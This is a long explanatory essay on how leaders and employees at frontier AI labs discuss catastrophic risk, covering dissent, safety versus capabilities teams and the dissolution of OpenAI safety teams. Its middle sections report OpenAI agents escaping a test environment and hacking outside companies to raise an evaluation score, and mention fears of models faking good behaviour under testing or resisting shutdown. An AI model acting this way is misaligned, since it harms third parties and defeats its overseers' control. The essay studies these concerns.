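Altman's emphasis has changed several times. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models, and signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that takeoff had begun and was turning out less strange than expected.

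On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and on 29 July he told reporters that he had discussed the need to do so with White House officials. Two OpenAI researchers went further in public. Leo Gao compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival required coordination to slow the race. Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

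Amodei has discussed the dangers and benefits of AI together. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay of October 2024, described what powerful AI could do for medicine and poverty, and explained that he usually talked about risks because they stood in the way of that future. In January 2026 he devoted *The Adolescence of Technology* to the risks, but argued that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was unrealistic. By 4 June his company was calling for a globally coordinated way to pause. Axios reported that it was the first frontier lab to do so explicitly. The company also said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code. In late July Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing.

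Anthropic's staff have said very alarming things on the record, as Hubinger did when he agreed with Coxon. Some have also criticised the company, though often as they were leaving. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week in February. One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people there, himself included, to let their values govern their actions.

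Hassabis talks about risk as a problem for institutions to manage. He too signed the extinction statement in 2023. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that on 14 July 2026 he proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release, at first voluntarily. His researchers write about risk in a similar way. In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a long technical plan for AGI safety that aimed to prevent harms including those severe enough to destroy humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked elsewhere in Google, left in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers without considering how his remarks affected the company. He had felt this constraint without being forbidden to speak, and he also said that Google had behaved responsibly.

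Meta's leaders have long treated warnings of AI catastrophe as mistaken. In 2017 Zuckerberg said that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were being pretty irresponsible. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that warnings of an existential threat were "complete B.S.", and often said that current systems were less intelligent than a cat. He also argued in public that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence while Meta was spending billions on them. Meta tolerated this open disagreement with its technical strategy from LeCun in particular.

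Zuckerberg returned to the subject in a July 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, quoted in Knapp's *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (2026). He said that talk at many other labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that the debate needed realism. He thought a single superintelligence could not be aligned with everyone at once, and he proposed giving powerful AI to as many people as possible so that no company or government could dominate the others. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) notes that he also acknowledged significant risks. He expected wide access to help with cybersecurity and wanted governments to coordinate on biological threats.

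He made the same complaint in writing, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes him as baffled that anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. That is a fair challenge to his rivals. Platformer also notes that his policy proposals suit Meta's commercial interests. The same is true of his rivals' proposals, since a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one.

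Some Meta employees evidently did not share chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's view of AI doom. Axios lists Meta among the companies whose staff signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for international tools to slow AI. The petition appeared on the same day as Zuckerberg's opinion piece on superintelligence in the *Wall Street Journal*.

Musk is the strangest case because he has been among the lab leaders most alarmed about AI. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. That July he launched xAI, arguing that an AI built to be as curious as possible about the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This approach to safety did not obviously require a large safety team. In February 2026 The Verge quoted one anonymous former employee who said that safety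 was "a dead org at xAI" and another who said that Musk regarded safety as a kind of censorship.

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on xAI's chatbot Grok, has made similar accusations under his own name. He left in September 2025 and sued the following June, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) summarises his complaint, which says that he repeatedly objected to the low priority of safety in Grok's development and worried that the chatbot might encourage discrimination or help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. According to the complaint, his concerns were confirmed when Grok compared itself to Hitler in 2025, and he then worked on re-evaluating its political bias. *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (Dunya News, 2026) reports his claim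 that attempts to put guardrails on Grok had made him a target for the company's leaders.

Kim told a New York City Council hearing much the same in October 2026, according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026). These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and Kim now runs an AI safety think tank (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). But if he is even roughly right, a founder can warn about AI for a decade and still run a company where it is dangerous to slow down a product.

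### Stating a risk, criticising a decision, proposing to stop

Leaders may permit some kinds of dissent more than others, a difference people often miss when they call a lab open or closed to dissent. An employee may be free to say that AI could kill everyone, but less free to say that last month's launch was reckless, and less free still to say that the company should stop training models.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI can say that they think the risk of an AI catastrophe is high. Hubinger and Gao did so under their own names, after their chief executives had made comparable statements. A high estimate also need not embarrass an employer, because it can serve as advertising.

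Companies find it harder to accept criticism of a particular decision, because whoever made it probably still works there. *Time* reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed an internal letter in May 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts. This suggests that a fair number of them thought they could object without ruining their careers. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 disagree about why they were fired. Their colleagues don't know who is right, and might well decide not to criticise the next launch.

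Leaders of frontier labs have accepted only the mildest proposals to stop. Altman wants governments, not companies, to decide when to slow development, and Anthropic wants a mechanism for everyone to pause together. An OpenAI employee who says the world should slow down is therefore saying something close to company policy, but one who says OpenAI should stop next week, whatever Google does, is asking colleagues to give up their work and perhaps much of their wealth, and is disagreeing with almost everyone who runs a frontier lab.

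OpenAI paused its own training after the July breach, so its leaders don't treat every halt as unthinkable. But people who pause training to fix a specific security failure expect to resume it, so such a pause is much easier to propose than one that lasts until somebody solves alignment.

Few named employees demand a unilateral halt. This does not prove that leaders have silenced the others, because many may sincerely think that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful company. Those who disagree have an obvious reason to resign or not to apply.

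### Who follows whom

If leaders set the range of acceptable views, employees should become bolder after their leaders do. What happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 does not clearly show this. Altman began talking about pacing and his researchers publicly demanded it, but their petition came only about a week after the breach was disclosed, too soon to tell who was following whom. Everyone had also just watched the same agents break into other companies, and Altman gave the breach as his reason for changing his mind. Employees of Google, Anthropic and Meta signed the petition too, and they had no obvious reason to take their cue from Altman.

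The two Axios articles differ slightly on who started the petition. In one, Altman says that OpenAI's researchers helped to shape it, while the other says that OpenAI did. In the first version, employees may have led and their chief executive endorsed the result. In the second, the company may have been managing its employees' dissent, or may simply have agreed with it.

Leaders have good reasons to follow their staff's views. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and got Altman his job back, so he knows better than most executives how much power employees have. Researchers who care about safety are also expensive to replace, so even an indifferent executive like the one Jasmine Sun imagined has a reason to sound concerned.

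Shared events can't be the whole explanation, because leaders drew different lessons from them. By late July 2026 Zuckerberg had also seen the news about OpenAI's agents, and he responded by calling for wider access. He had dismissed doomsday talk nine years earlier, when AI could do very little, and Altman was worrying about extinction before OpenAI existed. Leaders seem to fit new events into views they already held. People choose employers partly for those views, so some of the agreement between leaders and staff probably existed before the staff were hired.

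The clearest sign of a gap between executives and employees is Mills's November 2026 report for Axios. Her sources described arguments at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives were out of touch with how severe the dangers had become.

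OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's point about internal models is a real objection to simply not releasing them, since the July breach happened during an internal test. Neither reply addresses the complaint that executives are out of touch.

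Some employees think their bosses underestimate the danger, so they have not simply absorbed their bosses' opinions. They may have seen worse test results, or they may have alarmed one another over the autumn. They were willing to discuss stopping with colleagues and with a reporter, but Mills does not name them. By then their chief executives were discussing limits on AI quite freely. Altman had called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The anonymity is consistent with a company where employees can talk about slowing the industry but don't want to be known for wanting to cancel the next model. It is also consistent with ordinary confidentiality rules, which would make most employees reluctant to be named by a journalist on any subject.

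Mills also quotes a September post in which Hubinger shared an essay by Amodei on pacing the frontier and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In 2019, before Anthropic existed, Hubinger was the lead author of a well-known paper on how trained AI systems could come to pursue the wrong goals, so his worry can't have come from Amodei's essay. But the essay may have made it easier for him to express that worry as an Anthropic employee.

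## Why safety teams and capabilities teams talk about risk differently

A safety researcher and a capabilities researcher at the same lab can hear the same speech from their chief executive and still describe the danger in very different terms. Their jobs give them different information and reward different results. They may also have disagreed before the company hired them.

### Different data, different rewards

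Suppose a lab plans to release a model next month. The capabilities team has watched the model's scores rise since spring and remembers the problems the previous version couldn't solve. The safety team has spent that time trying to make it misbehave, perhaps by asking it for help with a weapon or checking whether it lies about a task it failed. Both sets of results are real, but neither is a fair sample of what the model will do, because safety testers look for bad behaviour and most capability tests don't record harm.

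Secrecy inside a company can keep safety and capabilities teams from forming a shared view of risk. In his July 2025 essay "Reflections on OpenAI", software engineer Calvin French-Owen wrote that OpenAI kept information in separate Slack workspaces with layered permissions, Gizmodo reports. A company may want such rules to prevent leaks, but they can also stop an engineer from reading a colleague's worrying test result.

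Capabilities researchers get credit when the model improves and ships on time, while safety researchers get credit for finding flaws before the public does. A capabilities researcher who discovers a reason for delay makes trouble for their own team, and a safety researcher who finds nothing for a year may start to wonder whether the company needs the job. These incentives can affect even honest researchers, because people naturally follow up the results their work depends on. Labs rarely disclose how they assess either group, so this is an inference from the jobs themselves. Business staff have different worries. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers are mainly concerned with superintelligence, while their labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

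People can agree that a test was inconclusive and still disagree about whether to release a model, because some want proof of danger before holding it back and others want proof of safety before releasing it. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared misuse. When the company retold that story in 2025, Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of "rewriting history". According to Fortune (2025), he objected that the new account subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

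### Friends and vocabulary

Many of OpenAI's early safety staff belonged to the effective altruism movement. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, describes its members in Silicon Valley as largely working, living, partying and sleeping with one another. Safety forums encouraged them to take jobs at the labs they thought most needed watchdogs. They brought a vocabulary in which a person's "timeline" is how soon they expect AGI, their "p(doom)" is the probability they give to catastrophe, and "acceleration risk" is the danger of making competitors hurry. A product manager who has never visited those forums will discuss a launch in terms of customers and deadlines instead.

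The words later spread through the industry, so using them no longer shows that someone works on safety. Hao has little sympathy for the movement and calls it cultlike, but her account suggests more disagreement within it than that word implies. Some people in the safety community wanted to stop AI development, while Dario Amodei wanted to speed up development and slow down adoption.

Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that "doomer," a term for people worried about AI risk, had become a low-status label in Silicon Valley, though less so at the labs, where many of the supposed doomers work. She thought the stigma mattered mostly because it discouraged impressionable young people from going into safety. If she is right, those who choose safety anyway will tend to be unusually convinced of the risk before they start, and differences in how safety and capabilities teams talk about risk may come as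 much from who joins each team as from what happens at work.

### One word for several jobs

Employees who say they work on "safety" may do almost unrelated work. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists three kinds of failure: people misusing AI, AI acting against human intentions, and disruption to society. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Lawfare that he preferred the broader phrase "impacts of AI" and began his list with conflict between America and China.

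At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter said that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he described separate groups for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness (the company's framework for severe risks), alignment, and the document that specifies how models should behave, as well as investigations teams. If OpenAI still had only the 3,000 employees it had in mid-2025, those 200 people would be about 7 percent of its staff.

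One of those 200 people might spend the day reducing how often ChatGPT encourages self-harm, and can measure progress by counting harmful replies. Another might worry that a future model will resist being switched off, but has nothing comparable to count because that model doesn't exist. When a manager announces that the new release is the safest yet, the first researcher may reasonably feel proud, while the second may think the announcement has nothing to do with the real problem.

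The same work can serve both safety and capabilities. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's alignment team had developed ways to make a model follow instructions and avoid toxic or false statements. Yet many on the team were uncomfortable with how quickly the company launched GPT-4 and built it into other products, and thought their safety work was insufficient. A growing number of them feared that more advanced models could threaten human existence. OpenAI's small trust-and-safety staff had a more immediate concern, abuse by users, and worked under such strain that some struggled with their mental health.

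### The tribes at OpenAI

In a 2019 memo, Altman described OpenAI's staff as divided into "tribes." Hao identifies three: an exploratory research group that wanted to advance AI's abilities, a safety group that worried about where this would lead, and a startup group that wanted to move fast and build products. The boundaries were blurry, and by her account the safety group did a great deal to make OpenAI's models more powerful.

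Amodei led much of the safety research. In 2017 one of his teams began training AI on human judgments of its behaviour, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. He wanted to try the method on something that could discuss human values, and told Hao in 2019 that this required "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". The existing model was too weak, so his researchers joined the effort to build larger ones. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer at once, when a few dozen was considered a lot. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued for growing the model more gradually. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should get ahead of less careful developers and then hold the model back while making it safe.

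The startup group had less reason to hold GPT-3 back. OpenAI built an interface that let other companies use GPT-3 in their products without getting a copy of the model. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's *Empire of AI*, the safety team feared that a program so good at writing code might rewrite its own and escape human control. OpenAI released the interface in June 2020 anyway, and afterwards largely overruled the team's requests for tighter controls. GPT-3 did not rewrite itself, but a start-up's product built on the model generated sexual material about children. Safety staff had been right to want more control over the product, although the first harm was not the one they had feared most.

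Amodei and several colleagues then left to found Anthropic. Disagreement about risk was probably not the only reason. In a timeline, The Decoder also lists disputes over who controlled the language models and who got the credit, and reports that Amodei repeatedly felt sidelined. Many who stayed were also suspicious of management because, Hao writes, they had watched projects begun for safety turn into commercial products and felt that the company had used their work against their values. That experience could make a safety researcher distrust the next launch even if the model looked harmless.

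The split at OpenAI continued after Anthropic's founders left. In *The Saga at OpenAI*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Hao explained that ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave each side new support for its view. Employees who had joined to build products saw huge demand, while those who had joined because a nonprofit could halt commercialisation saw 100 million people using a new technology in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that they had been right to want to slow down. Both sides knew about the same event, so unequal access to information can't fully explain why they drew opposite lessons.

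By then hiring was also changing the balance between the groups. If a company hires quickly enough, its average employee's views can change even if nobody changes their mind. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) described a divide between newer product and sales staff and earlier research and safety staff.

### An engineer's view

French-Owen's essay is a useful corrective to histories that rely on disaffected safety staff. He worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped launch Codex, its coding assistant. He said he left because he wanted a fresh start, not because of any drama. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the workforce grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 during his time there. He thought the company did more safety work than its online critics led people to believe, and that many people were developing safety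 systems. They dealt mostly with what he called practical risks, such as hate speech, political manipulation, self-harm and biological weapons. Some people also studied an intelligence explosion or AIs that seek power, which he called theoretical risks. He added that OpenAI published too little of its safety work.

His choice of words shows how one part of a company sees another. An alignment researcher would probably object to "theoretical" because it makes a danger sound remote. The division he saw is between harms that people might cause with a model and harms that a model might cause by itself. It isn't based on severity, since biological weapons are on the practical side of his list and could kill a great many people.

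French-Owen was an engineer on a product team that launched Codex in seven weeks, and the company restricted what each team could read, so he may have missed much of the alignment work. He joined in the month that the leaders of the team working on superhuman AI resigned. After about a year he was in the top 30 percent of employees by length of service (Willison, 2025), so most of his colleagues had not been there for the arguments over GPT-3. In another passage Willison quotes, French-Owen compares the early company to Los Alamos, where scientists built the atomic bomb, except that this group "happened to accidentally spawn the most viral consumer app in history".

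His description may also be out of date. OpenAI's *Research and releases* now lists work on detecting misaligned models and on isolating the environments where the company trains and tests them. OpenAI's own agents got out of such an environment in July 2026, which makes it much harder to treat an AI acting against its developers' wishes as only a theoretical risk. But the list doesn't show how many people do this work or whether the engineers building products read it.

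### Where Anthropic and Google DeepMind put safety work

In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic divided its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Alignment capabilities research develops methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, which also make them better products. Alignment science studies whether those methods work. An Anthropic researcher can therefore improve the product and believe, with some justification, that this is safety work. This arrangement should cause fewer misunderstandings than OpenAI's old division into tribes did, but staff may also find it harder to notice when a safety project has become a commercial one.

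Google DeepMind separates work on existential risk from work on current models more firmly. In a 2024 summary of their work, Rohin Shah and colleagues described their AGI safety team as the company's main group working on existential risk. A separate team within the same larger organisation handled the safety of the current Gemini models. This means concerns about loss of control don't have to compete for attention with concerns about harmful answers from current models. But it probably also means that the people who know the current product best talk less to the people who think about its successors.

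In 2024, after OpenAI moved its superalignment researchers into its broader research division, The Information covered the debate over whether safety and capabilities researchers should work together. OpenAI preferred this to keeping the safety researchers separate, and others in the industry also defended mixing the two groups, while critics took the move as a sign that OpenAI wasn't serious about safety. A safety researcher who works alongside the model's builders can see a problem earlier and explain it in terms they use. But that researcher may also be the only person in the meeting who wants a delay, and subjects in Asch's conformity experiments yielded far more often when they had no ally.

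Some safety researchers find allies at other companies. In July 2025 Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety for its Grok 4 model "completely irresponsible" because xAI had not published its test results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, which quotes them both, also reports that xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. Barak and Marks work for companies that compete with xAI and with each other, so they may have had commercial motives. Still, they appealed to much the same professional standard, which neither needed to learn from his company's leadership.

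### Do risk estimates differ by role?

No public survey compares what safety staff and capabilities staff at a frontier lab think about the risk of catastrophe. Field and colleagues list all 11 of their current and former lab participants only as research scientists. Anthropic's survey of its employees focused on AI's future capabilities and effects on jobs. Sun remarked that lab researchers quite often put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10 percent, but didn't distinguish between teams.

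Surveys of the wider field offer a rough substitute for comparing safety and capabilities teams directly. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent. In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The median of 44 answers was 30 percent. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) also asked its interviewees for the probability of an existential catastrophe, but they came from the safety field, so their answers can't show how the two groups differ.

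The two surveys can't show that joining a safety team makes anyone more worried, although the gap between 5 and 30 percent fits the common assumption that people who study the danger for a living think it is greater. People who thought the risk was negligible would seldom have chosen to specialise in it. The surveys are also hard to compare, because Bensinger's question covered outcomes less extreme than extinction and few people answered it, while most of Grace's respondents didn't work at a frontier lab.

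### People who don't fit

Some of the most prominent warnings have come from people who make models more capable. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining before he resigned from Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made automated AI research one of the company's main priorities, but Fortune (2026) reports that he warned about the dangers of recursive self-improvement in September 2026. Some researchers hope that self-improving systems would find a solution to alignment that humans have missed, while many safety experts fear that alignment wouldn't keep up with progress in other areas. A capabilities researcher can hold both opinions, and may have seen better than most how fast the systems are improving.

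Safety staff can also be quite relaxed about existing models. In a November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, but he worried about later ones, which people may not be able to supervise. A product engineer who hears "alignment is unsolved" and then uses a well-behaved chatbot all afternoon may think the safety team is exaggerating, although Hubinger would agree that the chatbot behaves well. In 2019, before he joined DeepMind, Shah said that advanced AI had roughly a 90 percent chance of being safe even without extra work by people like him, but he evidently thought the remaining risk justified a career in safety.

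### What changes when someone moves

Differences between teams could come from the evidence each sees, from loyalty to colleagues, or from views people held before they joined. The way to tell these causes apart is to watch people who change teams, such as an engineer who leaves pretraining to test models for dangerous behaviour.

If evidence explains the difference, an engineer who moves from pretraining to a safety team should change their opinion over several months of reading test results, and the change should last even if they later return to pretraining. They could become more or less worried. Someone who expected a scheming machine and found mostly clumsy mistakes might well become less worried. If loyalty explains the difference, the engineer would pick up the new team's phrases within weeks, before seeing much data, and would change their views most on questions that affect the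 team's standing, such as whether it should be able to delay a launch. Returning to pretraining would undo much of this change. If prior views explain the difference, the engineer's opinion would change very little after the move, because they were already worried when they asked to transfer.

The public cases are few and messy. Sutskever already thought superintelligence was near when he became co-lead of OpenAI's superalignment team in July 2023, so his worry seems to have come before the job. When Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI's safety group for DeepMind in 2019, he brought a memo arguing for larger language models. According to Hao, DeepMind later put more resources into them because of GPT-3. Loyalty to a safety team that supposedly opposed scaling doesn't easily explain Irving's belief in it, or Amodei's.

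Joshua Achiam, who had done safety research at OpenAI, changed his mind about commercialisation while still working there. He wrote in November 2023 that four years earlier he had been a firm "no" on any commercialisation, because he feared what the incentives would do to safety. He now thought Altman's record on safety was far from perfect but much better than the likely alternatives. Loyalty could explain this change, and Achiam disclosed that he had a financial interest in the company. But he had also spent those four years watching the effects of commercialisation, and he based his case largely on facts that outsiders could check.

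People who volunteer for a new team can't settle the question, because their views may be why they moved. A better test would be to survey employees before and after a company reassigns them for its own reasons. OpenAI nearly created those conditions in May 2024, when it dissolved the superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other groups, but it has published nothing about their views before or after the change.

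## What happens to risk views when safety teams lose standing

When OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, it moved about 25 people to new managers and gave the rest of the company evidence of how much the team's work had counted. A safety team's standing is its place in the hierarchy, including the resources it controls, the decisions it can delay and the leaders who listen to it. Standing affects what the team's members say about risk, and it can also change what colleagues elsewhere in the company believe.

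### Chips, launches and access

Suppose some alignment researchers suspect that a model behaves well only when it can tell that people are testing it. With enough computing power, they can train several versions and find out. Without it, they have only an argument, which is less likely to persuade their colleagues. If managers keep refusing them the computing power, any alarming result they might have found never appears, even though nobody has silenced them. An engineer who has seen no alarming results may then sincerely conclude that there is little to worry about.

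A safety team's authority to stop a launch matters from the start of a project. A product manager who knows that the team can stop a release will ask for its opinion in the first week. If the team can only advise, the manager can wait until the last week. The team's members then have a reason to save their objections for the worst cases, so that people keep inviting them to meetings. Their written warnings will also be milder than their private opinions.

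A safety team's access to leaders determines how fully its warnings reach them. A team whose head meets the chief executive every week can explain a worrying result in person, while a team three levels down has to rely on managers to relay it, and those managers have their own launches to protect.

Most employees never see a computing budget or sit in a launch meeting, but everyone hears when the company dissolves a safety team. They may conclude that leaders now think the danger is smaller, that the team was badly run, or that its head had annoyed someone. A young researcher can decide that safety is a poor career choice without knowing which of these is true.

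### Superalignment and the 20 percent

OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then running it on vast amounts of computing power. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

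*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never got close to that share. They said leaders routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, the extra capacity researchers could ask for between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

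The promise was vague, however. OpenAI offered the 20 percent "over the next four years" for work on superintelligence alignment, which it expected to involve many teams. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months. At 5 percent a year, the team should have received roughly 4 percent of the July 2023 total by then, and on the slowest schedule no more than 2 percent. So OpenAI did not necessarily break its promise, even though the team never had close to 20 percent. The refusals are better evidence of the team's standing, because its leaders repeatedly argued for more chips and lost, even though the team was far below its supposed allowance.

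Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike made these statements under his own name, and five of Kahn's anonymous sources supported them.

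Those five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, regretted it and never came back to work. They thought he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true. If the shortage did get worse after Sutskever stopped coming in, the team's resources had depended heavily on his relationship with the chief executive, and leaders could have cut those resources without changing their minds about superintelligence.

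Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They wanted more emphasis on rigorous testing of the models under development and less on theories about how to make later ones safe. This is a real disagreement about method, and someone as frightened as Leike could agree with them. Their position also favours work that helps the next product. But Superalignment did run experiments, including those in its December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

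### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage ran a smaller team called AGI Readiness, which studied how OpenAI and the wider world should prepare for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, after more than six years, OpenAI distributed his staff among other teams. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that his job had already shrunk. He had once worked on safety testing methods and current governance questions, but as OpenAI hired senior policy staff from politics and government, he was left working only on superhuman AGI. Silicon Valley calls this "getting layered". It happens to early employees at many fast-growing companies, so it need not reflect anyone's opinion about risk.

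Brundage gave different reasons for leaving. He said that OpenAI had put increasingly tight limits on what he could publish, and that people dismiss the industry's warnings about AI as hype. OpenAI said it was excited to follow his independent research and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models.

He also wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about them, they disbanded the readiness team while agreeing with its main conclusion.

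OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months and gave its head, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". The team had a rather different job from Superalignment, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it that team's successor. When Altman appointed Achiam in September 2024, he asked him to work across the company to get its parts, including its culture, ready for the mission. Closing such a team does little damage to alignment research, but it removes someone whose job was to get engineers and salespeople to talk about what the company was for. Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

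### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, left OpenAI as it merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Chen wrote that he wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

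Within weeks, there was a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. The team assessed whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, shortly after admitting that its agents had escaped a test environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and added a denial on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson explained that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

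The newspaper and the company agree that senior staff inside existing teams took charge of the separate risks, and that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on recursive self-improvement. They disagree about whether the people left doing this work still make up a team.

The change may also have been smaller than the headline implied. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that several teams shared the preparedness work. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, decided which safeguards a model needed.

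But Preparedness had kept losing its leaders. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 and became, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. Scandinaro lasted about five months. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Another said that the company kept its safety procedures so siloed that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. Employees who couldn't tell would have learned very little from a change of leader about whether OpenAI was becoming more or less careful.

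OpenAI described the 2026 changes as streamlining. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. He evidently meant more than safety work, since the company also shut down Sora, its video app.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left that autumn after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had helped draft the framework that Preparedness used and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him describing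 his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he thought they took too little care as they hurried from launch to launch.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers.

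Robinson complains about a lack of safety experience as well as about safety staff repeatedly losing to product staff. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long and sensational Chinese retelling of his essay, he said he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. He wanted several layers of protection, so that no single mistake could cause a disaster. A safety team with a veto but no such experience might not have satisfied him. He had considerable formal standing himself, but his essay suggests that it wasn't enough to change how the company worked.

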